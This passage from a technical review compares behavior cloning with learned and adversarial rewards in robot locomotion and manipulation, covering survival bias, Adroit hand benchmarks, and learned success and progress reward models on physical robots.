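Experiments on Hopper are consistent with the idea that drift causes the gain from a learned reward. With one demonstration, cloning scored 1% below the demonstrator when attempts lasted 100 steps, 37% below at 500, 79% below at 1,000 and 96% below at 2,000. The adversarial method scored 7% below the demonstrator at 100 steps, where its score was noisy, and no more than about 1% below in the longer attempts. With ten demonstrations, cloning still scored 44% below the demonstrator at 1,000 steps.

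These numbers are hard to reconcile with the near-perfect cloning that Li and colleagues obtained from one complete demonstration. Thinned demonstrations would explain the difference, but Xu and colleagues don't mention thinning in their appendix on the Hopper experiments. The result also doesn't hold for every body, since Foster and colleagues found that cloning's shortfall on Walker2d barely changed between 50 and 500 steps.

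### A reward for staying upright

The common adversarial reward −ln(1−D) has a survival bias. It is always positive, so it favors a policy that stays upright, even if none of its behavior resembles the demonstrations.

Kostrikov and colleagues measured how much a learned reward adds by replacing the trained discriminator with one that always output 0.5. Every step then earned the same reward of 0.69, so the demonstrations had no effect on the policy. On Hopper the policy still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the demonstrator's score and more than cloning achieved from thinned demonstrations. Hopper's true reward includes 1 point for each step that the robot stays up, so standing still for 1,000 steps would earn about 1,000.

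The same bias hurts when a task should end quickly. Suppose the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the attempt ends. A policy could instead step back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. In Kostrikov and colleagues' example, the best discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the step back. With rewards discounted by 1% per step, the direct route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, while the detour earns about 2.44. On a simulated arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, training with this reward failed completely, even with 600 full human demonstrations.

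Changing the formula can reverse the bias. ln D is always negative, so a policy can improve its total reward by falling early. A third formula, ln D − ln(1−D), can take either sign, but it is mostly negative at the start of training, when the discriminator easily identifies the policy's behavior. For example, it equals −2.20 at D = 0.1.

To correct the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues treated the end of an attempt as a separate state and let the discriminator learn its reward. If demonstrators never fall, ending in a fall earns a low reward, and if they finish quickly, finishing earns a high one. With this correction and four thinned demonstrations, their method still scored about as well as the original adversarial method, so the original's success in locomotion does not depend on the biased formula.

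Survival bias may account for much of what a policy learns on Hopper, but it cannot explain the gain on HalfCheetah, where attempts always run for the full number of steps and a bonus for lasting longer can't help. HalfCheetah had the widest gap of all in the 2016 results with four demonstrations. Falling may still play some part in that gap, because the body can land on its back and stay stuck.

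### Rewards learned from comparisons and rankings

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) learned rewards for simulated locomotion without demonstrations. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. On most of the simulated robot tasks, agents trained with about 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The simulated Hopper robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

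The researchers also removed the rules that end an attempt after a fall, because ending the attempt reveals information about the task. They replaced these rules with a penalty that the policy had to learn about, which removed one source of survival bias. But they compared their method only with reinforcement learning on the true reward, not with imitation. The backflip shows that people can teach a movement they could not easily demonstrate or describe in a formula, but it does not show a gain over cloning.

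Two methods from 2019 did have imitation baselines, and both aimed to outperform a poor demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which trains a reward model to give higher total reward to demonstrations that are ranked higher, then trains a policy on that reward. If the demonstrations show a robot running at slow to moderate speeds, with faster runs ranked higher, the learned reward may keep rising at speeds faster than any demonstrated.

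On simulated robots and Atari games, T-REX outperformed adversarial imitation and a form of cloning that doesn't need recorded actions. It often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The comparison is uneven because only T-REX had rankings of the demonstrations. But using the rankings just to pick the best demonstration and clone it would normally produce a policy about as good as that demonstration, so selection can't explain the cases where T-REX did far better.

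D-REX removes the need for someone to supply the rankings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proceeded as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the cloned policy with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions.
3. Assume that more noise means worse behavior, and rank the attempts accordingly.
4. Train a reward model on this ranking, and a policy on the reward model.

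D-REX also outperformed standard imitation methods and could surpass its demonstrator. It tests the learned reward more closely than T-REX does, because it starts from the same demonstrations as cloning and needs no further human judgments. It does practice in simulation, though, and it assumes that noise makes behavior worse, which is reasonable for a competent runner but would fail for a demonstrator barely better than random.

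### Style rewards on legged robots

In the work that brought adversarial rewards to real legged robots, the learned reward supplies only part of the training signal. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a four-legged robot to move at commanded speeds. When rewarded for speed alone, the robot learned to vibrate its legs rapidly with large forces. This could damage real hardware, and the researchers considered it too violent to try outside simulation.

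Engineers usually prevent this by writing penalties by hand, and the comparison system had 13 such terms. An adversarial motion prior replaces them with a discriminator trained on examples of natural movement, in this case 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. The discriminator looks at two consecutive states and learns to output 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot. From its output d, the style reward is

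style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 · (d − 1)²)

which equals 1 when d is 1, 0.75 when d is 0, and 0 when d is −1. The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times a hand-written task reward for matching the commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds.

In simulation, the robot followed its forward speed commands and used less energy for its weight and speed than it did with the 13 hand-written reward terms. It also changed gait as the commanded speed rose, as a dog does, and the trained policy worked on the real robot. Training took 4 billion simulated steps, or 16 hours on one graphics processor. The simulator varied friction, body mass and motor strength and pushed the robot at random, so the policy practiced recoveries that could not have appeared in 4.5 seconds of a healthy dog's movement.

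This is good evidence that a learned style reward can replace tedious manual design, but it isn't a pure test against imitation, because the task reward provides the goal and the baselines used other rewards. Ordinary cloning was impossible because the motion capture contains only the dog's positions, which the researchers fitted to the robot's body, and no motor commands to copy. Also, neither part of the reward is ever negative, so both favor staying upright whenever a fall ends the attempt.

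### Motion tracking on recent humanoids

Motion tracking also trains a policy by reinforcement learning on recorded movement, but its reward is a fixed formula rather than a learned network. At each moment, the reward is higher the closer the robot's pose is to the pose at the same moment in the recording. Escontrela and colleagues noted in 2022 that tracking generally reproduced complex movements better than purely adversarial methods did. But tracking held the robot closely to the recording, which made it harder to pursue another goal at the same time.

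Two prominent humanoid systems from 2025 rely on tracking. *ASAP* (He, Gao et al., 2025) fitted human movements to a humanoid's body, trained policies to track them in simulation, then used data from the real robot to correct for simulator errors. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong et al., 2025) used tracking to teach a real humanoid cartwheels, sprints and spinning jumps.

BeyondMimic also uses imitation. Once its tracking policies work, they can produce as many recordings as needed, including the joint commands that human motion capture lacks. A diffusion policy then learns from these recordings by supervised training, and simple cost functions can steer it toward new goals when it runs. By then the tracking policies have learned balance and recovery through reinforcement learning, and the diffusion policy copies a demonstrator with the same body.

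## Does a reward inferred from demonstrations help in dexterous manipulation?

Simulated hands have learned to open doors and hammer nails using rewards inferred from demonstrations, sometimes human ones. But there is much less evidence than in locomotion that this works better than cloning. In the clearest comparison, one method with an inferred reward matched or beat cloning on hand tasks, while adversarial methods did poorly.

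### The Adroit tasks

Most of the evidence comes from Adroit, a set of simulated tasks for a five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes three of them:

- **Pen:** the hand turns a pen to point in a given direction, which takes careful control of the fingers.
- **Door:** the hand unlatches a door and pulls it open, which takes coordinated movements of wrist and fingers.
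- **Hammer:** the hand picks up a hammer and drives a nail into a box, which takes a stable grip and a well-directed force.

In locomotion, a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's joint movements has mostly solved the task. In manipulation, a robot hand can reproduce them almost exactly and still fail, because a small error in a fingertip's position may let a hammer slip. Success depends on where the object ends up, and there may be little sign of that until late in the attempt.

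Survival bias can also affect the pen task, but not the door or the hammer, where attempts normally have a fixed length.

*Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard datasets as including 25 human demonstrations and 5,000 attempts by a trained expert policy. A method that works on the expert policy's plentiful, consistent data may not work on human data.

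### Half a million training runs

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 policies by adversarial imitation to find out which design choices matter. They used ten tasks. Five were locomotion tasks with demonstrations from trained policies. The other five were hand tasks: the pen with demonstrations from a trained policy, and the door and the hammer, each counted twice, once with demonstrations from a trained policy and once with human demonstrations. They left out the human pen data because it was a single very long recording.

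Each task came with 11 demonstrations, thinned to one step in every 20. A 200-step hand demonstration therefore supplied only ten state-action pairs.

The researchers sampled configurations at random. They varied 57 settings in a first round of more than 120,000 runs. They then dropped the options that clearly did badly and varied 43 settings in a second round of more than 250,000 runs. They mostly judged a choice by the 95th percentile of its results, which is roughly what an engineer could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

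The table shows final scores from the second round for the two tasks with both kinds of demonstrations. The original scores are relative to each task's demonstrator, but here they are on a common scale, where random actions score 0 and the trained demonstrator scores 100. The last three columns show the score a configuration needed to be in the top 10%, 5% or 1%.

| Task and demonstrator | Demonstrator's score | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
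|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, trained policy | 100 | 72 | 91 | 104 |
| Door, human | 29 | 7 | 24 | 66 |
| Hammer, trained policy | 100 | 108 | 126 | 137 |
| Hammer, human | 26 | 12 | 29 | 78 |

With human demonstrations, most configurations failed. Nine out of ten scored below 7 on the door task, a quarter of the human demonstrators' score. Configurations did much better in locomotion, where the top 10% scored at least 90 on four of the five bodies.

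The best configurations did far better than the human demonstrators, partly because of how the environment measures success. People lost reward when they stopped before the door was fully open. Some of the hammer demonstrations earned so little reward that Orsini and colleagues suspect they failed. A policy that consistently did what the successful demonstrators did would beat the human average, whether it learned by cloning or from a reward.

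Orsini and colleagues also ranked the configurations by each environment's true reward, which people who infer a reward usually don't have. The performance of the top 1% shows that adversarial imitation can learn these tasks from human data, which no earlier imitation study had done as far as the researchers knew. But it is weak evidence of how well a typical attempt would go.

### Keeping the discriminator from memorizing

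Eleven thinned hand demonstrations provide about 110 state-action pairs, few enough for a discriminator to memorize. It can then reject everything else, including good behavior, so the policy gets nearly the same low reward whatever it does. Regularization makes memorization harder by limiting how closely the discriminator can fit its data.

Regularization brought little or no improvement on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant once the other settings were good, but it mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks. Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between similar inputs, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, were only slightly worse.

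On the two tasks with human demonstrations, spectral normalization worked less well than a loss that assumes some of the policy's behavior is already as good as the demonstrations, where the usual loss treats all of it as wrong. Smaller discriminators that learned more slowly also worked better with human data. Orsini and colleagues take this as a sign that a discriminator easily overfits to the quirks of human demonstrators.

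Rescaling the observations before they entered the networks often changed performance more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm did. Whether it helped or hurt depended on the task.

### Why human demonstrations need different settings

Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons why human demonstrations are harder to learn from:

- **Pauses.** People sometimes stop to think. If a person waits for nine steps and moves on the tenth, the data say that waiting is the right action 90% of the time, and a policy that always picks the likeliest action would never move.
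- **Several valid actions.** People may respond to the same state in different ways. Cloning with a squared-error loss averages these responses, and the average of two good grasps may be a bad one.
- **Memory.** A person's next action may depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current state.
- **Variable length.** The demonstrators could end an attempt when they thought that the task was done, and some took more than 200 steps. The policy has to fill exactly 200, so it may be unable to match how often the demonstrators visited each state.

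The mismatch in length may explain why the best reward formula changed with the demonstrator. When the researchers corrected for early endings, ln D − ln(1−D) did best with demonstrations from trained policies, and −ln(1−D) did best with human ones. The formulas differ most in how they treat behavior that the discriminator is sure did not come from the demonstrator:

| D | −ln(1−D) | ln D − ln(1−D) |
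|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | −13.8 |

As D approaches zero, the reward in the middle column, −ln(1−D), also approaches zero, while the one on the right, ln D − ln(1−D), falls without limit. With an ideal discriminator, training on the right-hand reward minimizes a KL divergence, which becomes infinite if the policy visits any state that the demonstrator never does. Training on the middle one minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum. A policy that has to keep acting for 200 steps after a person would have stopped can't avoid some unfamiliar states, so a limited penalty probably suits it better.

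Differences in speed may also explain why human demonstrations worked better when the discriminator received only states, not actions. A policy that makes the same movement as a person, but faster or slower, passes through similar states with different actions. A discriminator that receives the actions will penalize the policy for that difference.

These explanations are plausible, but Orsini and colleagues did not test them separately. They had human data for only two environments and warn against general conclusions. Still, the differences are a problem for locomotion research too, because most of its benchmarks use synthetic demonstrations.

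The study compares versions of adversarial imitation with one another. It uses cloning only to initialize the policy, so its half a million runs don't measure any gain over cloning.

### A reward made from the cloned policy

A more direct comparison comes from Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*. Their method clones the demonstrator first, then turns the cloned policy into a reward:

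r(s, a) = α · [log q(a | s) − log p(a | s)]

Here q(a | s) is the cloned policy's probability density for action a in state s, p(a | s) is the density under a uniform choice of actions, and α scales the reward. The reward is positive when the cloned policy gives the action a higher density than a uniform choice would.

Suppose α is 1 and a joint command can range from −1 to 1, so its uniform density is 0.5. If the cloned policy gives the demonstrated command a density of 4, the reward for that command is ln(4/0.5), or 2.08. A command with a density of 0.05 gets a reward of −2.30. In a state far from any demonstration, the cloned policy should give every command the uniform density, so every reward is 0. A policy that has drifted away can therefore collect more reward by returning to states near the demonstrations.

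The method works only if the cloned policy gives all actions roughly equal probability in unfamiliar states. Ordinary networks tend to output extreme commands there, which would produce arbitrary rewards. Watson and colleagues changed the network's final layer to make its output nearly uniform away from the data. They also kept the policy close to the cloned one during reinforcement learning, because training could diverge without this limit.

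This design keeps the benefit of starting from a cloned policy, which adversarial imitation quickly loses. In the coherent method, the cloned policy is already the best policy for the reward at a certain level of randomness in its actions. Reinforcement learning then reduces that randomness and learns through practice which actions lead back to familiar states. When Watson and colleagues started two other reward-learning methods from a cloned policy, both quickly unlearned it.

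On Adroit, with demonstrations from trained policies and ten training runs per setting, the method matched or surpassed cloning, while the adversarial-style methods performed poorly. It also needed less practice than a method given both the demonstrations and the true reward, and often reached the same final performance.

The reward comes from the cloned policy, so most of the gain over cloning must come from practice. "Matched or surpassed" includes cases with no gain. The researchers also reported each policy's performance at the point in training where its true return was highest, even if it later got worse. An engineer without the true reward would have to find that point some other way.

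A small example in the same study shows a kind of failure that practice can prevent. A policy had to get from a starting state to a goal while avoiding a forbidden state. Under normal conditions, cloning, adversarial imitation and the coherent method all matched the demonstrator's score of 1.237. Watson and colleagues then added a wind-like disturbance that the policies had not met in training. The demonstrator's score fell to 0.052. Adversarial imitation scored 0.043 and the coherent method 0.044, but cloning scored only 0.002. An object slipping unexpectedly in a hand might have a similar effect, but the example is only an analogy because it had a limited set of states and known dynamics.

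For human demonstrations, Watson and colleagues switched from the five-fingered hand to a robot arm that had to lift an object, place a can and fit a nut onto a peg. Their first reward was usually positive, so survival bias discouraged the policy from finishing the tasks. They fixed this by making the reward negative.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the approach to large behavior models, which are large robot policies trained on demonstrations. These models are a good test because a method with an inferred reward would have to improve on an already strong cloned policy.

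### Learning from demonstrations without actions

Cloning isn't possible when the demonstrations are videos that don't record the joint commands. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, taught the Adroit hand to open a door from videos of 25 human demonstrations. The door's location changed at every attempt, so the policy could not simply replay one recording.

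Their reward measures how close the policy's behavior is to the demonstrations, with no discriminator:

1. Before reinforcement learning, a network learns to represent video frames so that frames from the same stage of the task lie close together.
2. At each step, the method matches what the policy's camera sees to the nearest demonstrated frames still available.
3. The policy earns 5 · exp(−d), where d is the average distance to those frames. A perfect match earns 5, a distance of 1 earns 1.84, and a distance of 2 earns 0.68.
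4. The method uses up the matched frames, so the policy has to go through the whole demonstration and can't keep repeating an easy part of it.

After 1.5 million simulated steps, the policies consistently opened the door in tests over ten training runs. Attempts ended as soon as the door was open, so a bias toward long attempts would have made success less likely. This is good evidence that a reward inferred from human video can teach a hand to do a task. However, Dadashi and colleagues compared their method with cloning only in locomotion, so the door result does not show that it beats imitation with recorded actions.

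Success on the door also doesn't carry over to every hand task. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) tried to teach the pen task, and a door task with a simple gripper, from demonstrations that recorded states but not actions. The existing methods they tested, including several adversarial methods and one that guesses the missing actions and then clones them, failed on both tasks even with more demonstrations. Their own method also struggled when it relied on demonstrations and rankings that it generated automatically.

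It succeeded once Sikchi and colleagues added ten attempts recorded during reinforcement learning and ranked by the true reward. The reward model was then trained to score the better of two attempts higher, even when neither was a demonstration. Demonstrations show only what success looks like, but these rankings can guide a policy that has not yet succeeded. A method that learned its reward from rankings alone did not come close to the expert's performance either.

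The rankings are extra supervision derived from the true reward, so the result doesn't show a gain from a reward inferred from demonstrations alone. It suggests that a lack of information about partial success limits learning on some manipulation tasks. On the gripper task, the method still worked when 60% of the rankings were noisy, so careful labeling may not be necessary.

None of these studies compares an inferred reward with cloning on the same human demonstrations of a five-fingered hand. Watson and colleagues used such a hand but no human demonstrations with it, and Dadashi and colleagues used human videos but no cloning baseline. Orsini and colleagues had both human demonstrations and cloned policies but did not report how well cloning did alone. So the size of the gain is unknown in the case that matters most for practical robots.

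### A contact-rich game

A recent test outside hand manipulation shows how both methods can struggle with contact. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) studies a robot version of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnets under the board to move pegs and knock a ball into each other's goal. A policy receives the positions and velocities of the pegs and ball as 12 numbers, and chooses a velocity for its peg 50 times a second. An attempt ends when the ball or a peg falls into a goal, or after five seconds.

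For cloning, the researchers recorded up to 5 million steps of play by an expert policy trained with reinforcement learning. They trained cloned policies on 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million of these steps, with five training runs at each size. At every size, the cloned policies' goal difference was about 0.015 goals per attempt worse than the expert's, and more data did not clearly improve it.

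The cloned policies did get better at predicting the expert's actions. On new data, they explained 44% of the variation in those actions with 80,000 steps and 67% with 5 million. Compounding error would explain why they predicted better but did not play better, and Sohm and colleagues favor that explanation.

Compounding error isn't the only possible cause. The network had only two layers of 64 units and may have been too small to represent the expert, which more data can't fix. The researchers did not try other architectures. They also did not isolate the effect of the opponent, who can push the game into unfamiliar states even when the policy makes no mistake.

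They then trained a policy with adversarial imitation for about 5 million steps, and it tended to sit passively near the center. The table compares it with a policy cloned from 80,000 steps of human play, with each policy playing against a copy of itself.

| Average per attempt | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Goals scored | 0.102 | 0.116 |
| Share of attempts ending with the peg in a goal | 15.7% | 20.1% |

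The adversarial imitation policy scored slightly more often than the cloned policy but made more serious errors with its peg. When the two played each other, it scored about 1.36 goals for every goal by the cloned policy. The contest was uneven because the adversarial policy could move its peg at up to 1 meter per second and almost always did, while the cloned policy never went above 0.331 meters per second. Sohm and colleagues also trained only one policy of each kind, so the difference could be partly due to chance in training.

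To see what the discriminator had learned, they varied the distance between the peg and the ball and kept the rest of the state fixed. The discriminator's output D was consistently higher when the peg was closer to the ball, which is sensible, but it only ranged from 0.50 to 0.52. With the common reward −ln(1−D), this is a range of 0.69 to 0.74, so a policy would gain very little by moving the peg to the ball.

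An output near 0.5 can mean that a policy has become indistinguishable from the demonstrator, but this policy played badly. Sohm and colleagues caution that the discriminator may have learned to tell the policy from the expert by speed instead of by how well they played, because the expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 meters per second. They also paused the discriminator's training whenever it became too accurate on the policy's behavior, which may have helped keep its output flat. The result shows that a discriminator can rank states correctly and still provide a weak reward, though a better-matched setup might have done better.

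Cloning also had a practical advantage. Sohm and colleagues ran a policy cloned from the full 5 million steps on the physical robot without further training. It worked, though it reached the ball less often than the expert and took longer to recover after losing it, as it had in simulation. They did not deploy the adversarial policy, whose commands were five times faster than those their motor model covered reliably.

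## What do learned success and progress rewards add in robot manipulation?

Success and progress models score how well a robot did a task, not how closely it moved like a demonstrator. The evidence that training with them beats imitation in manipulation is stronger than the evidence for discriminator rewards on the Adroit hand, and much of it comes from physical robots. In the most carefully matched experiment, robots that practiced with a learned success reward completed every test trial on ten tasks, while imitation with about the same human effort averaged a 54% success rate. But nearly every gain also involved extra practice, and many involved human corrections, so the reward model explains only part of the gains. The robots had simple grippers, not five-fingered hands.

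### How the reward models learn

The simplest learned reward is an image classifier that gives 1 when the camera images show a finished task and 0 otherwise. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained one for each task on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which a person usually collected in five minutes by steering the robot. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data. Because a classifier checks every step of an attempt, even a low error rate can produce false successes, so the researchers added examples of its mistakes where necessary.

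If we measure progress by elapsed time in a successful video, the target for frame t of T is t/T. But a network trained only on successes may learn that progress always rises with time. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by playing part of each video backwards. Suppose a robot grasps a cup at frame 60 of a 100-frame video. The training video might run forward to frame 60 and then back to frame 40, which looks like the robot dropping the cup. The target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. *ReWiND* also trains the network on videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the target is always 0.

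Other reward models start from a vision-language model, a large network that already relates images to text. RoboReward, a 2026 model by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, scores attempts from 1 to 5. Its training data include simulated failures, made by pairing videos with instructions they don't match.

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. Because it is hard to say how far along a failed attempt was at each moment, the model learns from failures by predicting which of two videos shows the task done better. It also estimates progress and success at every frame of a single video.

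*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts one vision-language model in three ways. One version estimates progress in steps of 0.1, one decides whether the task is complete, and one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal.

Reward models trained only on successful demonstrations may never see the states that a poor policy reaches. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg et al., 2026) avoided this by training on simulated states from both expert and random behavior, ranked by the simulator's reward. Its model picked the better of two states more than 80% of the time when their normalized rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7. It did worse on larger differences, because a cube that has just slipped from a gripper looks much like one still in its grasp. The method requires a hand-written reward, so it lets an existing criterion be applied to camera images but doesn't add a new one.

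### Three ways to use the scores

**Online reinforcement learning** uses the scores as rewards while the robot practices. Of the three uses, only this one requires practice during training.

**Advantage conditioning** trains a policy on recorded attempts, both good and bad. A value network estimates how many steps remain until success. If the estimate falls from 100 to 80 over ten steps, the robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10, so the advantage of its actions is +10. The policy learns by ordinary supervised training, but its input includes a label that is positive if the advantage was above a threshold and negative otherwise. When the robot runs, the label is always set to positive.

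For example, if a policy uses two grasps equally often, and one is labeled positive 90% of the time and the other 30%, the better grasp makes up 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, of the positive examples. Asking the policy for a positive action therefore raises that grasp's share from 50% to 75%.

**Filtering or weighting** clones recorded attempts but favors the better ones. Advantage-weighted regression multiplies each action's cloning loss by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage and β sets how selective the weighting is. With β = 10, an action with an advantage of +10 gets a weight of 2.72 and one with −10 gets 0.37, so the policy still copies poor actions to some degree.

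### A success classifier with human corrections

HIL-SERL, an online system from Luo and colleagues, starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot then practices, and a person takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. Each training batch draws half its examples from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from a record of the practice. The person steps in less often as the policy improves. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training.

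The imitation baseline was HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger that starts from a cloned policy and lets a person decide when to take over. The researchers gave it the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and aimed for a similar number of corrections in each. Corrections were impractical for two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, so the baselines there were policies cloned from 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

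HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on every task in the table.

| Task | Imitation success | Imitation time (s) | HIL-SERL time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing belt assembly | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Jenga whipping | 8% | – | – |
| USB grasp and insertion | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| RAM insertion | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| IKEA shelf, top panel | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard assembly | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
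| Object flipping | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| IKEA shelf, side panel 1 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| SSD assembly | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| IKEA shelf, side panel 2 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Object handover | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Cable clipping | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |

A policy that succeeds in all 100 trials could have a true success rate of about 97%, but the gap on most tasks is far too large to be chance. The average time to complete a task also fell from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds. Reinforcement learning favors speed because it discounts later rewards. With a discount of 1% per step, a reward of 1 for success counts as 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. Cloning trains a policy to copy a person's actions, so it doesn't reward moving faster than that person.

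HG-DAgger and reinforcement learning made the same number of attempts, so the amount of practice does not explain the gap. HG-DAgger learns only from what the person did, while reinforcement learning also uses the robot's own successes and failures. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on a success signal. It doesn't show that the classifier is better than a person pressing a button after each success, and no baseline cloned only the attempts the classifier labeled successful.

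To find out how much the corrections mattered, Luo and colleagues removed them on three tasks and raised the number of demonstrations to 200.

| Success rate | RAM insertion | Dashboard assembly | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

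The first two rows use the same number of demonstrations, so comparing them shows what practice with the classifier reward adds. Practice raised success by 36 points on RAM insertion and 54 on object flipping, but did worse than cloning on dashboard assembly. That task requires two arms to grasp, lift and align a part before the robot gets any reward, and the robot apparently never got far enough to learn from its successes. Adding corrections allowed it to learn the task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, reinforcement learning failed on all three tasks.

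### General reward models and online practice

Training a separate classifier for each task requires new labels each time. ReWiND's progress model instead takes the instruction as input, so it can score tasks that have no recorded demonstrations. In simulation, Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained it on 20 tasks with five demonstrations each, plus outside robot data. They then let policies practice eight new tasks for 100,000 steps, with three training runs per task.

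The policies reached a success rate of 79% (the average of the middle half of the results), compared with about 40% for the best rival reward model. Policies that received only a bonus for true success stayed near zero, although they practiced just as much. Most of the improvement in this test therefore depended on feedback about partial progress.

On a physical two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. The tasks included folding a towel and putting a cup on a plate. With the same procedure, a rival reward model raised success only from 8% to 10%.

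The starting policy that scored 12% had already trained on demonstrations with ReWiND's rewards through offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data without new practice. A person also signaled each true success and reset the scene. The result shows that practice with a good progress reward improved a weak policy, but it doesn't measure the gain over pure imitation.

Liang and colleagues replaced the human success signal with Robometer, which provided the rewards and decided when the robot had succeeded, so people only reset the scene. They started from a general-purpose policy trained on a large set of robot demonstrations and left its weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead adjusted the random noise from which the policy generates its actions.

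| Task (20 trials each) | Before practice | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The bowl policy took about 45 minutes to train. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. On the bowl task, the two reward models differ by six successes in 20 trials, so chance could account for some of that gap. The gains over the starting policy are much less likely to be due to chance. But that policy had not trained on demonstrations of these tasks. A few dozen demonstrations might also have raised its success rate considerably, but the experiment did not test this.

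In simulation, Wu and colleagues started with a stronger baseline, a large policy they had fine-tuned by imitation. They then trained it for about 768,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward during practice | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No practice (imitation baseline) | 55.6% |
| Simulator's true reward | 60.7% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9% |
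| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' three rewards added together | 55.3% |
| RoboReward | 53.4% |

The best learned reward added 3.3 points, and the true reward added only 5.1. A perfect reward model would therefore not have helped much more with this amount of practice and this algorithm. The evidence for a gain is weak, because each result comes from a single trained policy and repeated evaluations of the imitation baseline had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

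### A large policy that learns from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied advantage conditioning to much longer tasks. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, started with a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot commands. It had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Their method, Recap, then works as follows:

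1. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, with a person correcting some attempts.
3. Have people label each attempt as a success or failure.
4. Train the value network on all the data. Each step costs 1, and a failure costs a large constant.
5. Retrain the policy with labels for positive and negative advantage. Human corrections always count as positive.

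The value network is the learned part here, since a fixed formula computes the reward from a label that a person supplies. The table compares the final policy with the one fine-tuned on demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it measures both speed and reliability.

| Task | Robot experience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up about 50%; success already near its maximum |
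| Box assembly | Two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled |
| Varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | Autonomous attempts and corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | Autonomous attempts and corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In a separate test, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often caused the earlier policy to fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or further demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

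The baseline was not trained on its own attempts at the task, so these gains combine the effects of practice, human success labels and the value network. On box assembly, espresso and varied laundry, they also include the effect of corrections, which would have helped an imitation policy too. The robot received no corrections on the T-shirt and collar tasks, so those results are easier to interpret. The fine-tuned baseline was better than ordinary supervised training would have produced because its pre-training already used advantage labels, and the gap from a policy trained only by imitation was wider.

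### Reward-weighted cloning as a control

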